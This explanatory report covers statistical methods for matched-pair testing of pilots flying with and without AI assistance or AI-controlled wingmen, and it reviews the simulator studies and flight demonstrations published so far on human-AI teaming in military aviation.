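Suppose pilots fly 40 matched pairs of missions that each end in success or failure:

| | Team succeeds | Team fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone succeeds | 22 | 2 |
| Pilot alone fails | 10 | 6 |

The team succeeds in 80% of missions and the pilot alone in 60%, an augmentation effect of 20 points. In 28 pairs, both arrangements had the same result, so those pairs don't favour either. The evidence comes from the 12 discordant pairs, in which one arrangement succeeded and the other failed. If the arrangements were equally good, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test gives the chance that 12 tosses would split 10–2 or more unevenly in either direction:

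*p* = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 4,096 ≈ 0.04

The 1, 12 and 66 are the numbers of ways to get zero, one and two heads, and 4,096 is the number of possible sequences. The result is below the usual 5% limit, so testers would call the difference statistically significant.

If an analyst ignores which flights were paired and treats the same data as two separate groups of 40, the corresponding exact test gives a *p* of about 0.09. The margin of error on the 20-point gain grows from about 16 points to 20.

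The 28 other pairs still affect the size of the gain. If the same 12 discordant pairs had come from 400 pairs instead of 40, *p* would still be 0.04, but the gain would be only 2 points. Testers should therefore report the whole table.

Some statisticians think McNemar's exact test is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. The exact test gave a false positive in only 2% of cases on average, well below the 5% allowed, which means that it also misses real differences. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the "mid-*p*" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. In this example it gives a *p* of 0.02. For 80% power to detect a 25-point difference, it needed an average of 43 pairs across their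 settings, compared with 49 for the exact test. Testers should choose a version before they see the results.

With the exact test, five discordant pairs can't give a significant result even if all five favour the team, because *p* is then 0.06. A mission that is too easy or too hard produces few discordant pairs, so testers learn little from many of its flights about which arrangement is better.

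A significant result also doesn't mean the test was large enough. If the true rates matched those in the table, a repeat with 40 pairs would have only about a 65% chance of reaching significance, even with a less conservative version of the test. For 80% power, testers would need about 57 pairs (114 flights), compared with 82 flights per arrangement (164 in total) without pairing.

### Several pairs from one pilot

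These calculations assume that every pair is independent, but a test may have only a few pilots, who each fly several pairs. Pairing cancels out differences in pilots' general skill, but some pilots may gain more from the AI than others. If so, a pilot who saves more time than average in one pair will tend to do so again in the next, and the second pair will add less new information than a pair from another pilot.

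The loss depends on the correlation between differences from the same pilot, written *ρ*, which is separate from the *r* between the two flights of a pair. If each pilot flies *m* pairs, the variance of the average difference grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Suppose six pilots fly four pairs each and *ρ* is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the 24 pairs carry as much information as 24 / 1.6 = 15 independent pairs. Twelve pilots flying two pairs each would give the equivalent of 20. However many pairs the original six pilots fly, they can't provide more information than 30 independent pairs would. If new pilots are available, recruiting them is usually better than asking the same ones to fly again.

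Ignoring this dependence makes results look more certain than they are. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the margin of error on one reading test for language models. In the success example, if the 40 pairs came from ten pilots and *ρ* was 0.2, a *p* of 0.02 would rise to about 0.07.

A simple remedy is to average each pilot's differences and analyse one number per pilot. Nugent and Kleinman (2021), in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, simulated trials in which whole groups received a treatment that had no effect. With few groups, the false-positive rate of one common method was often above 5%, while that of a t-test on group averages stayed close to 5% throughout. Each group received only one treatment, but the same reasoning applies to pilots who fly both arrangements. With only six averages,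 the multiplier for the 95% margin of error rises from 1.96 to 2.57, so the average gain must be larger to count as significant.

### Pairs with one flight missing

Even with good rules for voiding runs, testers will sometimes end up with a solo flight that has no team flight to match it, or the reverse. If the cause has nothing to do with the arrangement or the result, they can drop the incomplete pair and lose only some precision.

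They can also keep the surviving flight by using a mixed-effects model, which estimates the average gain while allowing for differences between pilots and between missions. In a laboratory experiment described in *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research*, deleting half the measurements at random left the model's estimates close to those from the full data. Simple averages for each subject were no longer valid, because they did not account for how many measurements each subject had left. The surviving flight adds little when *r* is high, because most of its value lay in the comparison with its partner.

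These methods can't correct for data that are missing for a systematic reason. *Confidence intervals construction for difference of two means with incomplete correlated data* combines complete and incomplete pairs, but assumes that the missing data are unrelated to both treatment and outcome. That assumption would be false if, for instance, testers cancelled team flights whenever the data link looked unreliable.

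When it is unclear why a flight is missing, testers can calculate the result for the best and worst cases. Suppose the success example had four pairs besides its 40 complete ones, and in each of the four the pilot succeeded alone but the team's flight is missing. If the team would have succeeded in all four, its gain is 18 points and the exact *p* stays at 0.04. If it would have failed in all four, the gain is 9 points and *p* is 0.45, so the conclusion depends on what testers assume about the missing flights.

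### Many measures at once

Testing even a few measures carries a real risk of a false finding. The A-10 and F-35 comparison had two critical measures for each of its three missions, such as targeting time and engagement time for close air support. If these six measures were independent and the aircraft were equally good, testing each at the 5% level would give about a 26% chance of finding at least one false difference.

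Testers can keep the full 5% limit for the mission outcome they chose in advance and use Holm's procedure for the other measures. Suppose four secondary measures have *p*-values of 0.008, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. The smallest is significant because it is below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. The next is above its limit of 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167, so the procedure stops with one significant result, compared with three if no correction were used.

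Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one false finding, which is suitable if a single claim could decide a contract. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. It would keep three of the four results here, and it makes more sense when engineers only want a list of problems to investigate. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either correction to every comparison, so that users can't correct only the few they want to report. Testers also need to correct every comparison they make of pilots' workload ratings, radio delays and eye-tracking data.

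Checking one measure repeatedly causes a similar problem. A tester who checks the results after every ten pairs, and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05, has about a 13% chance of a false finding by the fortieth pair. Testers who want the option to stop early should plan the checks in advance and use a stricter limit at each one.

### "No significant difference" is not equivalence

A *p* above 0.05 does not show that two arrangements perform equally well, for instance that a cheaper display is as good as the current one. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that such a result can arise because there is no meaningful difference, or because the sample was too small or too variable to detect one. A test with three pairs will almost never find a significant difference, even if the arrangements do differ.

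Testers can show that the difference is too small to matter, though no test can prove that it is exactly zero. They first set a margin, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends basing on the smallest effect of interest. In back pain research, for example, that may be the smallest change at which patients say they feel slightly better, which *Making 'null effects' informative* gives as 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale. For an intercept, it could be the shortest delay that would let an intruder cross the defended line.

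Suppose testers decide that a difference of less than 10 seconds between two displays is unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one to try to rule out that the new display is at least 10 seconds slower and the other that it is at least 10 seconds faster. They can rule out both if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within 10 seconds of zero.

With 26 pairs, a standard deviation of 36 seconds and a new display that is 3 seconds slower on average, the interval runs from 9 seconds faster to 15 seconds slower. The difference isn't significant, but the displays could still differ by more than the margin. With 110 pairs and the same average, the interval would run from about 3 seconds faster to 9 seconds slower, which is within the margin and so shows equivalence. Testers would need about 110 pairs for 80% power to show equivalence if the displays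 were truly equal, more than four times the number needed to detect a 20-second gain.

An air force that wants to replace a crewed wingman with a cheaper uncrewed one often needs to know only that the team isn't much worse, which it can check with a non-inferiority test. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* describes a study of this kind, in which stroke patients had both an ordinary ward round and one by video on the same day. The researchers scored each assessment as correct or incorrect and set a margin for how much worse the video round could be. Choosing a margin for combat is harder, because someone has to decide how many extra failed missions would be acceptable in exchange for the savings.

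### No accidents in 40 flights

Suppose the team flies 40 times without a collision. If the true chance of a collision is *p* per flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.072. Testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 7%, or one flight in 14. A rate near that limit would be disastrous in service.

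The "rule of three" gives a quick approximation. With no events in *n* trials, the upper 95% limit is about 3/*n*, or 7.5% for 40 flights. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30. The full formula also works at other confidence levels, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out for small medical trials. At 99% confidence, the limit after 40 flights with no events is about 11%.

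Pairing doesn't help testers estimate how often the team will collide, because the solo flights provide no information about that rate. Forty pairs contain 80 flights, but only 40 of them involve the team. To show that the collision rate is below 1%, testers would need 299 team flights without a collision, and to show that it is below one in 1,000, they would need almost 3,000. If a few pilots fly most of the missions, the true upper limit on the rate may be higher than these figures suggest.

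The medical guide also includes a question about how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. Testers would hardly overlook a collision, but they could easily miss a pilot's brief confusion about who was flying. If nobody was checking for such confusion, 40 flights "without incident" are weak evidence that it didn't occur. Testers can learn more from the same flights by recording the smallest distance between the aircraft on each flight. Several very close passes would be a warning long before the first collision, although their absence would not prove that the collision rate was low.

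## What simulator and laboratory comparisons have found

Researchers have run many simulator experiments in which people work with AI-controlled aircraft, but few also have the same person fly the mission without the AI. Most compare two versions of the team, such as one with accurate advice and one with inaccurate advice. These experiments provide good evidence of which kind of team works better, but much weaker evidence of whether the pilot is better off in a team at all.

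Some simulator work is demonstration rather than comparison. Defense News' *Navy F-35 pilots train to wield drones with touchscreen tablets* (2026) describes a US Navy exercise in which F-35 pilots used tablets to direct several collaborative combat aircraft at once. The exercise shows that pilots can do this, but it does not show what difference the drones made.

### One pilot, with and without help

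The experiment closest to a matched pair put the AI in the pilot's own aircraft. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, asked people to fly a simulated Rafale fighter, hit several ground targets, refuel in the air and stay clear of missiles and no-fly zones. Each participant flew the mission twice with no help, twice with a simple autopilot they could switch on to hold height and heading, and twice with an AI that recommended when it should take over and fly towards the next goal. The participant could accept or refuse the AI's recommendations. The mission stayed the same, but the map coordinates, call signs and radio frequencies changed from flight to flight.

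| | No help | Autopilot | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Strikes missed | 33% | 13% | 8% |
| Workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

The AI arrangement scored 24 points higher than flying without help but only about 8 points higher than flying with the autopilot, so about two-thirds of the apparent benefit came from automation that fighters have had for decades.

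Practice may explain some of the rest. The protocol lists the flights in the order no help, autopilot, AI advice, repeated once. If everyone followed it, participants had on average two more flights of practice before the AI flights than before the flights without help. If they improved by 5 points with each flight, practice alone would account for 10 of the 24 points between AI advice and no help, and 5 of the 8 points between AI advice and autopilot.

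Paul and colleagues call this a pilot study and report neither the number of participants nor any significance tests. The published averages suggest that the study was very small, because almost all of them are multiples of one-eighth and the missed-strike figures match 8, 3 and 2 out of 24. That would fit four people who each flew every arrangement twice against three targets. The result is weak evidence of how much the AI helps, but it is a reason to run a larger experiment that balances the order of the arrangements.

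### Directing several aircraft

Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, tested software that does part of a pilot's work in turning a plan into orders for several uncrewed jets. Eight experienced German Air Force pilots took part in a fighter simulator. In two missions they scheduled every task for their uncrewed jets by hand, and in two similar missions a planning agent fitted each new task into the existing plan. The pilots had uncrewed jets in both arrangements, so the comparison shows the effect of the planning agent, not the extra aircraft.

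Pilots assigned a task 0.9 seconds faster on average with the agent (95% confidence interval about 0.3 to 1.6 seconds). This probably understates the benefit, because Heilemann and colleagues first removed every assignment that took longer than 20 seconds. Most of those were manual assignments in which the new task affected others already in the plan, and the agent helped most when tasks affected each other in this way. The interval is also probably too narrow, because the analysis treated more than 400 assignments by eight pilots as independent.

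The pilots could also give one order to the whole group and let the agent divide up the work, which was 9.5 seconds faster than ordering each jet separately. They kept 96 of the 105 tasks the agent assigned and reassigned the other nine, all of which the agent had given to the pilot's own fighter. Those nine tasks illustrate Wojton and colleagues' point that a machine teammate can create work for the human, although the pilots could easily pass the work back.

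In a second experiment, each pilot flew six full missions with different mixes of crewed fighters, uncrewed jets and swarms. Every pilot completed every mission, and none reported feeling overwhelmed. This is encouraging, but completion can't show which mix is best when pilots succeed with all of them, and nobody flew without uncrewed aircraft. The simulated jets were also unusually dependable, and Heilemann and colleagues recommended building some failures into later studies.

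A later doctoral thesis from Munich, Dudek's *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (2025), looks at how the software should help and reports four simulator studies with German fighter pilots. One study compared an AI that proposes an order with an AI that waits for the pilot's order, then points out problems and suggests alternatives. The second AI could help pilots notice the system's errors, but pilots took longer to give their orders with it. Dudek recommends choosing between the two case by case. The delay is probably acceptable for a pilot planning a strike ten minutes away, but probably not for one under attack.

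Advice may also make people feel able to handle more aircraft. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), people directing a group of search drones believed they could manage 7.5 drones with an advising agent and 6.8 without it. A one-sided test of the difference gave a *p* of 0.039, but a two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The drone counts are also participants' own estimates of what they could manage, which may be wrong.

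There is little evidence on how many drones a pilot can keep track of. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) tested five military helicopter pilots, who gave tasks to up to seven drones from a cockpit simulator but did not have to fly. From time to time the pilots had to look at a particular drone on the map, and an eye tracker recorded how long they took to find it. The median was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven.

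Shillig and colleagues expected pilots to be able to track five to seven objects, and conclude that they can track considerably fewer. The data don't support such a firm conclusion, because none of the differences were statistically significant and the times did not rise steadily. The number of drones also grew during the session, so the pilots had the most practice when they had the most drones, which could have hidden a real decline.

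Pilots' performance may depend less on the number of aircraft than on what the pilots have to do at a given moment. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes an experiment in which certified pilots supervised four drones successfully, even in complex situations, but did worse when they had to detect and avoid incursions. A test without unexpected events could therefore make supervising four drones seem easier than it is.

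### When the AI's advice is wrong

The German planning experiments gave pilots reliable software, but Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, deliberately gave people some bad advice. Their 28 participants, half of them military pilots and half people with almost no flying experience, sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four collaborative combat aircraft against enemy air defences. In each mission they had to tell real targets from decoys among five contacts. A tablet combined the drones' sensor data into a confidence score, which was accurate in some missions and misleading in others. Participants were supposed to treat a contact as a target if its score was above 80%. Everyone flew all four missions, in one of four orders, so differences in skill and practice had much less effect than in Paul and colleagues' experiment.

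Participants identified contacts more accurately when the advice was good, or at least started well. They also trusted the system more in those missions, rating it 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.4 in the others. So they noticed the bad advice, but it still made them less accurate. When the advice changed from good to bad or from bad to good during a mission, their trust did not change significantly. A pilot whose AI works well until the enemy starts jamming might therefore keep relying on it for too long.

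The experiment had no run without advice, so it can't show whether good advice was better than none or bad advice worse than none. Scielzo and Lin's text also describes the advice in one mission as good at first, while their table lists it as bad throughout. The text and table differ on another mission as well.

One faulty drone in a group of four may damage trust less than a faulty summary of all four. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a simulator study in which fighter pilots watched four uncrewed jets for errors and chose one for a strike. Contrary to earlier research, an unreliable jet did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust, though this doesn't show that trust stayed the same. Blaming one aircraft may have been easier for these pilots than finding the fault in a combined score was for Scielzo and Lin's participants.

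Pilots can also be poor at judging an AI's proposals while flying. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) had 40 young military aircrew fly a low-level route in a virtual-reality fighter. Every 90 seconds, the aircrew saw an image of a possible target with a statement about its position relative to a landmark, and had ten seconds to judge whether the statement was correct. Half the statements were wrong.

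In the first flight, participants were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. Eighteen then spent 45 minutes practising the same kind of judgement on an ordinary computer, while the other 22 did nothing. In a second flight the next day, the trained group's error rate fell from 48% to 25%, and the other group's from 51% to 43%. Training therefore reduced errors by about 15 percentage points more than a second flight alone did. The trained group's average response time also fell from 7.5 to 6.0 seconds, and the other group's from 7.9 to 7.1 seconds.

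The training exercise closely matched the test, so the gain might be smaller for other judgements. The experiment also used no working AI, and pilots would quickly stop using a real one that was wrong half the time. Even so, a test plan that relies on the pilot to approve every target should check that pilots can tell good proposals from bad ones under these conditions, because if they can't, their approval adds delay and very little protection.

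### Getting to know an AI teammate

A test can also underrate an AI if the pilots haven't learned how to use it. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared three ways of introducing people to an AI partner. Sixty students and university staff played a game in which a human-controlled aircraft and an AI-controlled one searched for targets and identified enemy weapons. The AI followed fixed rules. Its aircraft was harder to damage than the human's, so it made sense to give it the dangerous job of approaching the weapons.

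Twenty participants read a six-page description of the AI, 20 practised with it for one round, and 20 had only a basic briefing. All of them then played four rounds with the AI:

| Introduction | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic briefing | 1,275 | 236 |
| Document | 1,287 | 140 |
| Practice round | 1,295 | 253 |

The averages are nearly the same, but the experiment could easily have missed a useful difference. If the standard deviations describe differences between participants, the true effect of a practice round could be anywhere from a loss of about 140 points to a gain of about 180.

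Both of the better-prepared groups sent the AI to identify weapons sooner than the briefing-only group, which gradually adopted the same tactic. Participants who had read the document tended to leave all the dangerous work to the AI. This usually earned them around 1,300 points but made it impossible to finish early for a bonus. Seven participants instead directed the AI so closely that they neglected their own aircraft, and some of them failed the round.

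All three groups had the AI in every scored round, so the results can't show whether it helped anyone. Two groups flew their practice round alone, but that round was for learning the game. The results do show that people's tactics with an AI can still be changing after several rounds, and that what the testers tell them affects which tactics they try first. A matched-pair test that begins an hour after the pilots meet the AI could therefore measure a way of working with it that they would abandon a week later.

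### Taking a pilot away

Airline research studies teaming by removing a human instead of adding an AI. If one pilot performs worse than two in the same cockpit, the difference estimates what the second pilot contributed beyond the existing automation. An AI meant to replace that pilot would have to make up that difference.

NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration used a Boeing 737-800 simulator and 18 airline crews to compare two pilots at the controls, a reduced crew with one of the two away resting, and a single pilot. The crews faced six kinds of trouble, including a hydraulic leak and a drive shaft failure. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Drive Shaft Failure*, by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, examines the latter. Different crews flew the different arrangements, so the comparison was not matched.

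NASA's Randall Bailey and colleagues reported in 2017 that single pilots had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews, and rated safety and their own performance as significantly worse. The pilots overcame the failures in every arrangement, so recording only whether the aircraft landed safely would not have shown a difference between one pilot and two.

ALPA, the main North American airline pilots' union, says the study concluded that single-pilot flying poses an unacceptable safety risk in an emergency. The pilots' ratings do give reason for serious concern. But the union campaigns to keep two pilots in the cockpit, and its summary leaves out that the single pilots coped with every failure. Still, a few dozen flights without an accident are too few to show that single-pilot flying is safe enough for airlines.

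In 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reached a more careful conclusion about flights in which one pilot rests during the cruise while the other flies alone. It found that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate, with current cockpits, that this was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Like a non-inferiority test, this approach puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove a pilot.

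The comparison with AI wingmen is only approximate. A second airline pilot shares the aircraft and can take over if the first falls ill, which an AI in another jet can't do. Removing a colleague also removes the work of talking to them, while adding an AI gives the pilot something new to supervise. Experiments with better automation could make the comparison closer. Germany's aerospace centre (DLR, 2025) tested a display that divides tasks between airline pilots and automation at different levels, and the first results suggested that it could provide useful support.

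### Battle managers on the ground

The US Air Force's DASH experiments of 2025 compared people with and without AI more directly, but they tested decisions made on the ground. The participants were battle managers, who decide which aircraft or weapons should deal with which threat. In the second experiment, the Air Force said, software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. In the third, people working without AI typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were workable. The best software was up to 90% faster, and 97% of its options were workable.

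These differences are much larger than any in the cockpit studies. They mostly compare the software's output with the human teams' output, so they measure the AI's skill at generating plans more than the skill of a human and an AI together. Quoting the best of several programs also slightly overstates the software's performance. A commander can carry out only one plan, so having 30 times as many options helps only if someone can pick a better one in time.

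A battle manager can give such a list full attention, but a fighter pilot would have to read it while flying. The aircrew Hurault and colleagues tested struggled with just one yes-or-no question every minute and a half.

### Evidence from other human-AI teams

Cockpit studies are few and small, so studies of human-AI teams in other fields are also useful. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams. Most of those studies took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real use.

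The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone is the most useful collection for matched-pair testers because it includes only experiments that measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the human and AI together outperformed the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large augmentation effect. But they did worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), a negative synergy effect.

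Two of the experiments show how this happens. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they were right 69% of the time. In the other, people classified pictures of birds. They were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and together 90%. The AI was equally accurate in both experiments, but people were better at identifying birds than at spotting fake reviews, so they probably had a better idea of when to overrule it.

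The same pattern held across the whole collection. Combining humans with AI usually beat either alone when the humans were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also showed losses on tasks that involved making decisions, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

The collection is partly out of date, because its experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and many used AI much weaker than today's. The same researchers' 2026 review of experiments with generative AI also found this pattern. Stronger AI could make negative synergy more common, because the human would be the weaker partner in more tasks.

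The warning applies directly to a pilot who shares one aircraft with an AI and can overrule it. AI pilots already beat humans in simulated dogfights, so a human who often steps in during close combat would probably make the result worse. The warning applies less well when the AI flies a separate aircraft as a wingman, because in most of the experiments the human and the AI judged the same question and the human had the final say. Only three of the roughly one hundred experiments gave each of them a different part of the job in advance, too few to show a clear gain or loss. A pilot who chooses the targets while the AI does the flying is closer to those three experiments than to the rest.

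### When teams gain, and what it costs the pilot

Across these studies, AI tends to help when it takes over a whole job that the pilot can easily check, such as holding a course or fitting a task into a schedule. It tends to help less, or do harm, when the pilot must judge its advice quickly and with little independent information. The human's own habits, such as micromanaging the AI or trusting first impressions for too long, also cause problems.

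Better results didn't generally come with a higher workload:

| Comparison | Performance | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice against no help (Paul and colleagues) | Better | Lower |
| Trained against untrained aircrew (Hurault and colleagues) | Better | No detectable difference |
| Practice with the AI against a basic briefing (Bowers and colleagues) | About the same | More effort and frustration |
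| One airline pilot against two (NASA) | Failures overcome in both, but self-rated performance worse | Higher |

The lower workload in Paul and colleagues' experiment was to be expected, because the AI took over flying that the pilot would otherwise have done. The result is less reassuring when the AI flies a separate wingman, because the pilot still does all of their own flying and also has to direct another aircraft. The nearest evidence on that is still the Apache helicopter test, where a human-operated drone sometimes distracted the crews.

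None of these cockpit experiments had the same fighter pilots fly a mission alone and then with an AI wingman, and scored both runs by the mission's outcome. Existing simulators could support such a test. Heilemann and colleagues' pilots flew missions from take-off to landing, and Scielzo and Lin balanced the order of their conditions. A research group could combine the two methods and add a solo run for each pilot.

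## What flights of pilots with AI-controlled aircraft have shown

Since 2024, people in the air have directed AI-controlled jets over Iowa, Florida, Nevada and California. Unlike the X-62A and VENOM flights, these flights put the human and the AI in separate aircraft. They show that the radios, displays and software can work together in flight, but the published accounts contain almost no evidence on whether the pilots performed better with the AI-controlled aircraft than without them.

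| Flight | What the person decided | What the software did | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle manager in an L-39 with two L-29s, 2024 | Which enemy each L-29 attacked | Flew, used the radar and fired simulated missiles | Both simulated enemies defeated |
| F-16C and F-15E pilots, each with two XQ-58As, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | General claims of lower workload and better effectiveness |
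| F-22 pilot with an MQ-20, October 2025 | Which mission profile to fly | Flew the profile | Link and tablet worked |
| F-22 pilot with an MQ-20, announced February 2026 | Manoeuvres, waypoints, patrols and attacks | Carried out the orders and made some decisions from its own sensors | Messages and orders got through |
| F-22 pilot with a YFQ-44A, October 2026 | High-level tactical directives | Worked out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks | The aircraft carried out the directives |

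### Two AI-flown jets and a battle manager

Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa have described their trials in the most detail. In 2023, two L-29s flown by AI, with pilots aboard, located and jammed a target, while a scripted virtual fighter acted as battle manager. The trials could show only that the AI did a job that a pilot might otherwise have done. Aerospace Testing International credits them with showing that AI could make missions more effective by reducing fighter pilots' workload, but because a script managed the battle, there was apparently no fighter pilot whose workload could have fallen.

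The 2024 series began with the AI alone. In the first test, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI for Air-to-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024), one L-29 flew eight test cases per flight against a virtual opponent, from head-on fights to evading missiles. Tom Schnell, a professor at the Iowa laboratory, said the complete system performed even better in live flight than in simulation, but the company gave no scores for either. In the second test, the AI chose the tactics for two L-29s, which successfully engaged two virtual opponents.

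In the third test, which repeated that scenario, a human served as battle manager for the first time in the series, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management of AI-Controlled Aircraft* (2024). The L-29s defeated both enemies.

Of these flights, the second and third tests come closest to a matched pair. The baseline would be the AI alone, so any difference would show the effect of having the battle manager choose the targets. The L-29s had just succeeded without a human choosing their targets, and a person could easily choose worse. But both tests succeeded, so the outcomes show no difference. The time taken or the number of missiles fired might have shown one, but Lockheed Martin published neither.

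The order of the tests would also have weakened the comparison. The AI flew first without the battle manager, and Gabe Beard, the programme manager, said it had become better at moving from simulation to real flight between the first two tests. If it improved again before the third, the gain would have looked like the battle manager's contribution.

Miguel Morales, a technical lead on the trials, told Aerospace Testing International that the aim was to make the team more effective "using the same number of platforms". Testing whether the trials achieved this requires a different baseline, with human pilots flying the L-29s under the same battle manager. This would have been unusually easy to arrange because an L-29 can carry a pilot, so the jets, simulated enemies and missiles could all have stayed the same.

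### Fighter pilots with two drones each

In 2025, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58As in an air combat training scenario in Florida. The flights reduced workload and improved situational awareness and mission effectiveness, according to *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025), an article from the Air Force Research Laboratory's public affairs office. The article includes no workload ratings or mission scores, and no baseline for the workload comparison. Directing two semi-autonomous drones is probably less work than steering two by remote control, but it could still be more work than flying without drones.

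The Air Force may have the data to answer this question. Eglin Air Force Base's *Valkyrie test missions advance AF human-machine teaming* reports that the 40th Flight Test Squadron ran the flights and that the results will inform later development. Neither account says whether the pilots chose the targets, approved each shot or only monitored the drones. Even a published score would be hard to interpret without that information.

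An F-15E carries a pilot and a weapons officer, while an F-16C normally carries only a pilot. Testers could have the same F-15E crews fly one run with the pilot directing the drones and another with the weapons officer directing them, to see how much it helps to give the job to someone who isn't flying.

### The F-22 flights

D'Urso reported that the Air Force plans to pair collaborative combat aircraft with the F-22 first. The F-22 has a single seat, so its pilot has no other crew member to share the work with.

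On 21 October 2025, an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 Avenger, an uncrewed jet that serves as a stand-in for the newer aircraft. The MQ-20's maker, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, announced that the new radios had provided communications from the tablet to the drone (GA-ASI, 2025). The test was meant to assess the connection between the two jets and a ground station (McDonald, *GA-ASI, Lockheed Martin, and L3Harris team for crewed-uncrewed connectivity flight test*). Lockheed Martin (2025) also said that human-machine teaming improves situational awareness and survivability, which may be true, but a successful radio test is not evidence for it.

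Lockheed Martin also described the cockpit interface as simple and intuitive. The year before, after flying in a jet with a tablet, General Atomics vice president Michael Atwood had said it was "really hard to fly the airplane" while thinking about a second aircraft, as quoted in TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. Atwood's company sells the drones, so Atwood had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty, but this is one person's recollection, probably of a different setup. A workload rating from the F-22 pilot would have been better evidence and would have taken less than a minute to collect.

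The next F-22 flight with an MQ-20, which GA-ASI (2026) announced in February, used a wider range of orders. The pilot could change the drone's route, send it on patrol or tell it to engage a simulated airborne threat. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) noted that details remained undisclosed, so outsiders don't know how many orders the pilot gave, how quickly the drone responded or whether it would have hit its target.

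In May, GA-ASI (2026) announced that an F-35 pilot had directed an airborne MQ-20 over a satellite link while the F-35 was on the ground. This was a useful test of the link, but the pilot did not have to fly at the same time, which is what makes directing a second aircraft difficult.

The October 2026 flight used a YFQ-44A instead of the stand-in. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the service called it a demonstration of "airborne tactical command and in-flight control". The flight showed for the first time that an F-22 pilot can direct this aircraft. General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, said it showed the advantage that teaming gives the service's forces. To show an advantage, the Air Force would also need to know how the pilot performs without the YFQ-44A.

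In November, Stassis reported a flight of several collaborative combat aircraft under Shield AI's Hivemind software. The flight tested how the aircraft coordinated with each other, so it isn't evidence of how well a human would work with them.

### A working link can add nothing

Suppose an F-22 pilot and a YFQ-44A drone face two intruders. The pilot assigns one to the drone, the order arrives at once, and each aircraft shoots down its target. If the F-22 would have stopped both intruders alone, the drone gave the pilot more to do without improving the result, even though every part of the system worked.

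The flights are also weak evidence of how reliably the link works. If all three F-22 flights had used the same equipment, their success would rule out only success rates below about 37%, with 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is greater because the equipment differed and companies can choose which flights to announce.

These flights still had to come before any comparison, because if half the orders never reached the wingman, the results would mostly reflect the effect of a bad radio.

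### The December 2026 exercise

The largest test so far, the exercise Emerald Flag, had just begun as of early December. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Nevada to Florida for it, according to Trevithick and Altman (2026) in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* also calls it the largest evaluation of these aircraft to date.

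Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations at the Experimental Operations Unit, had said in September that the drones would join older fighters and stealth fighters in an attack on enemy air power, testing the whole chain of command and action live for the first time. He hoped the exercise would build pilots' trust in the aircraft. It would also answer technical questions, such as whether the radio and the button for designating a target worked.

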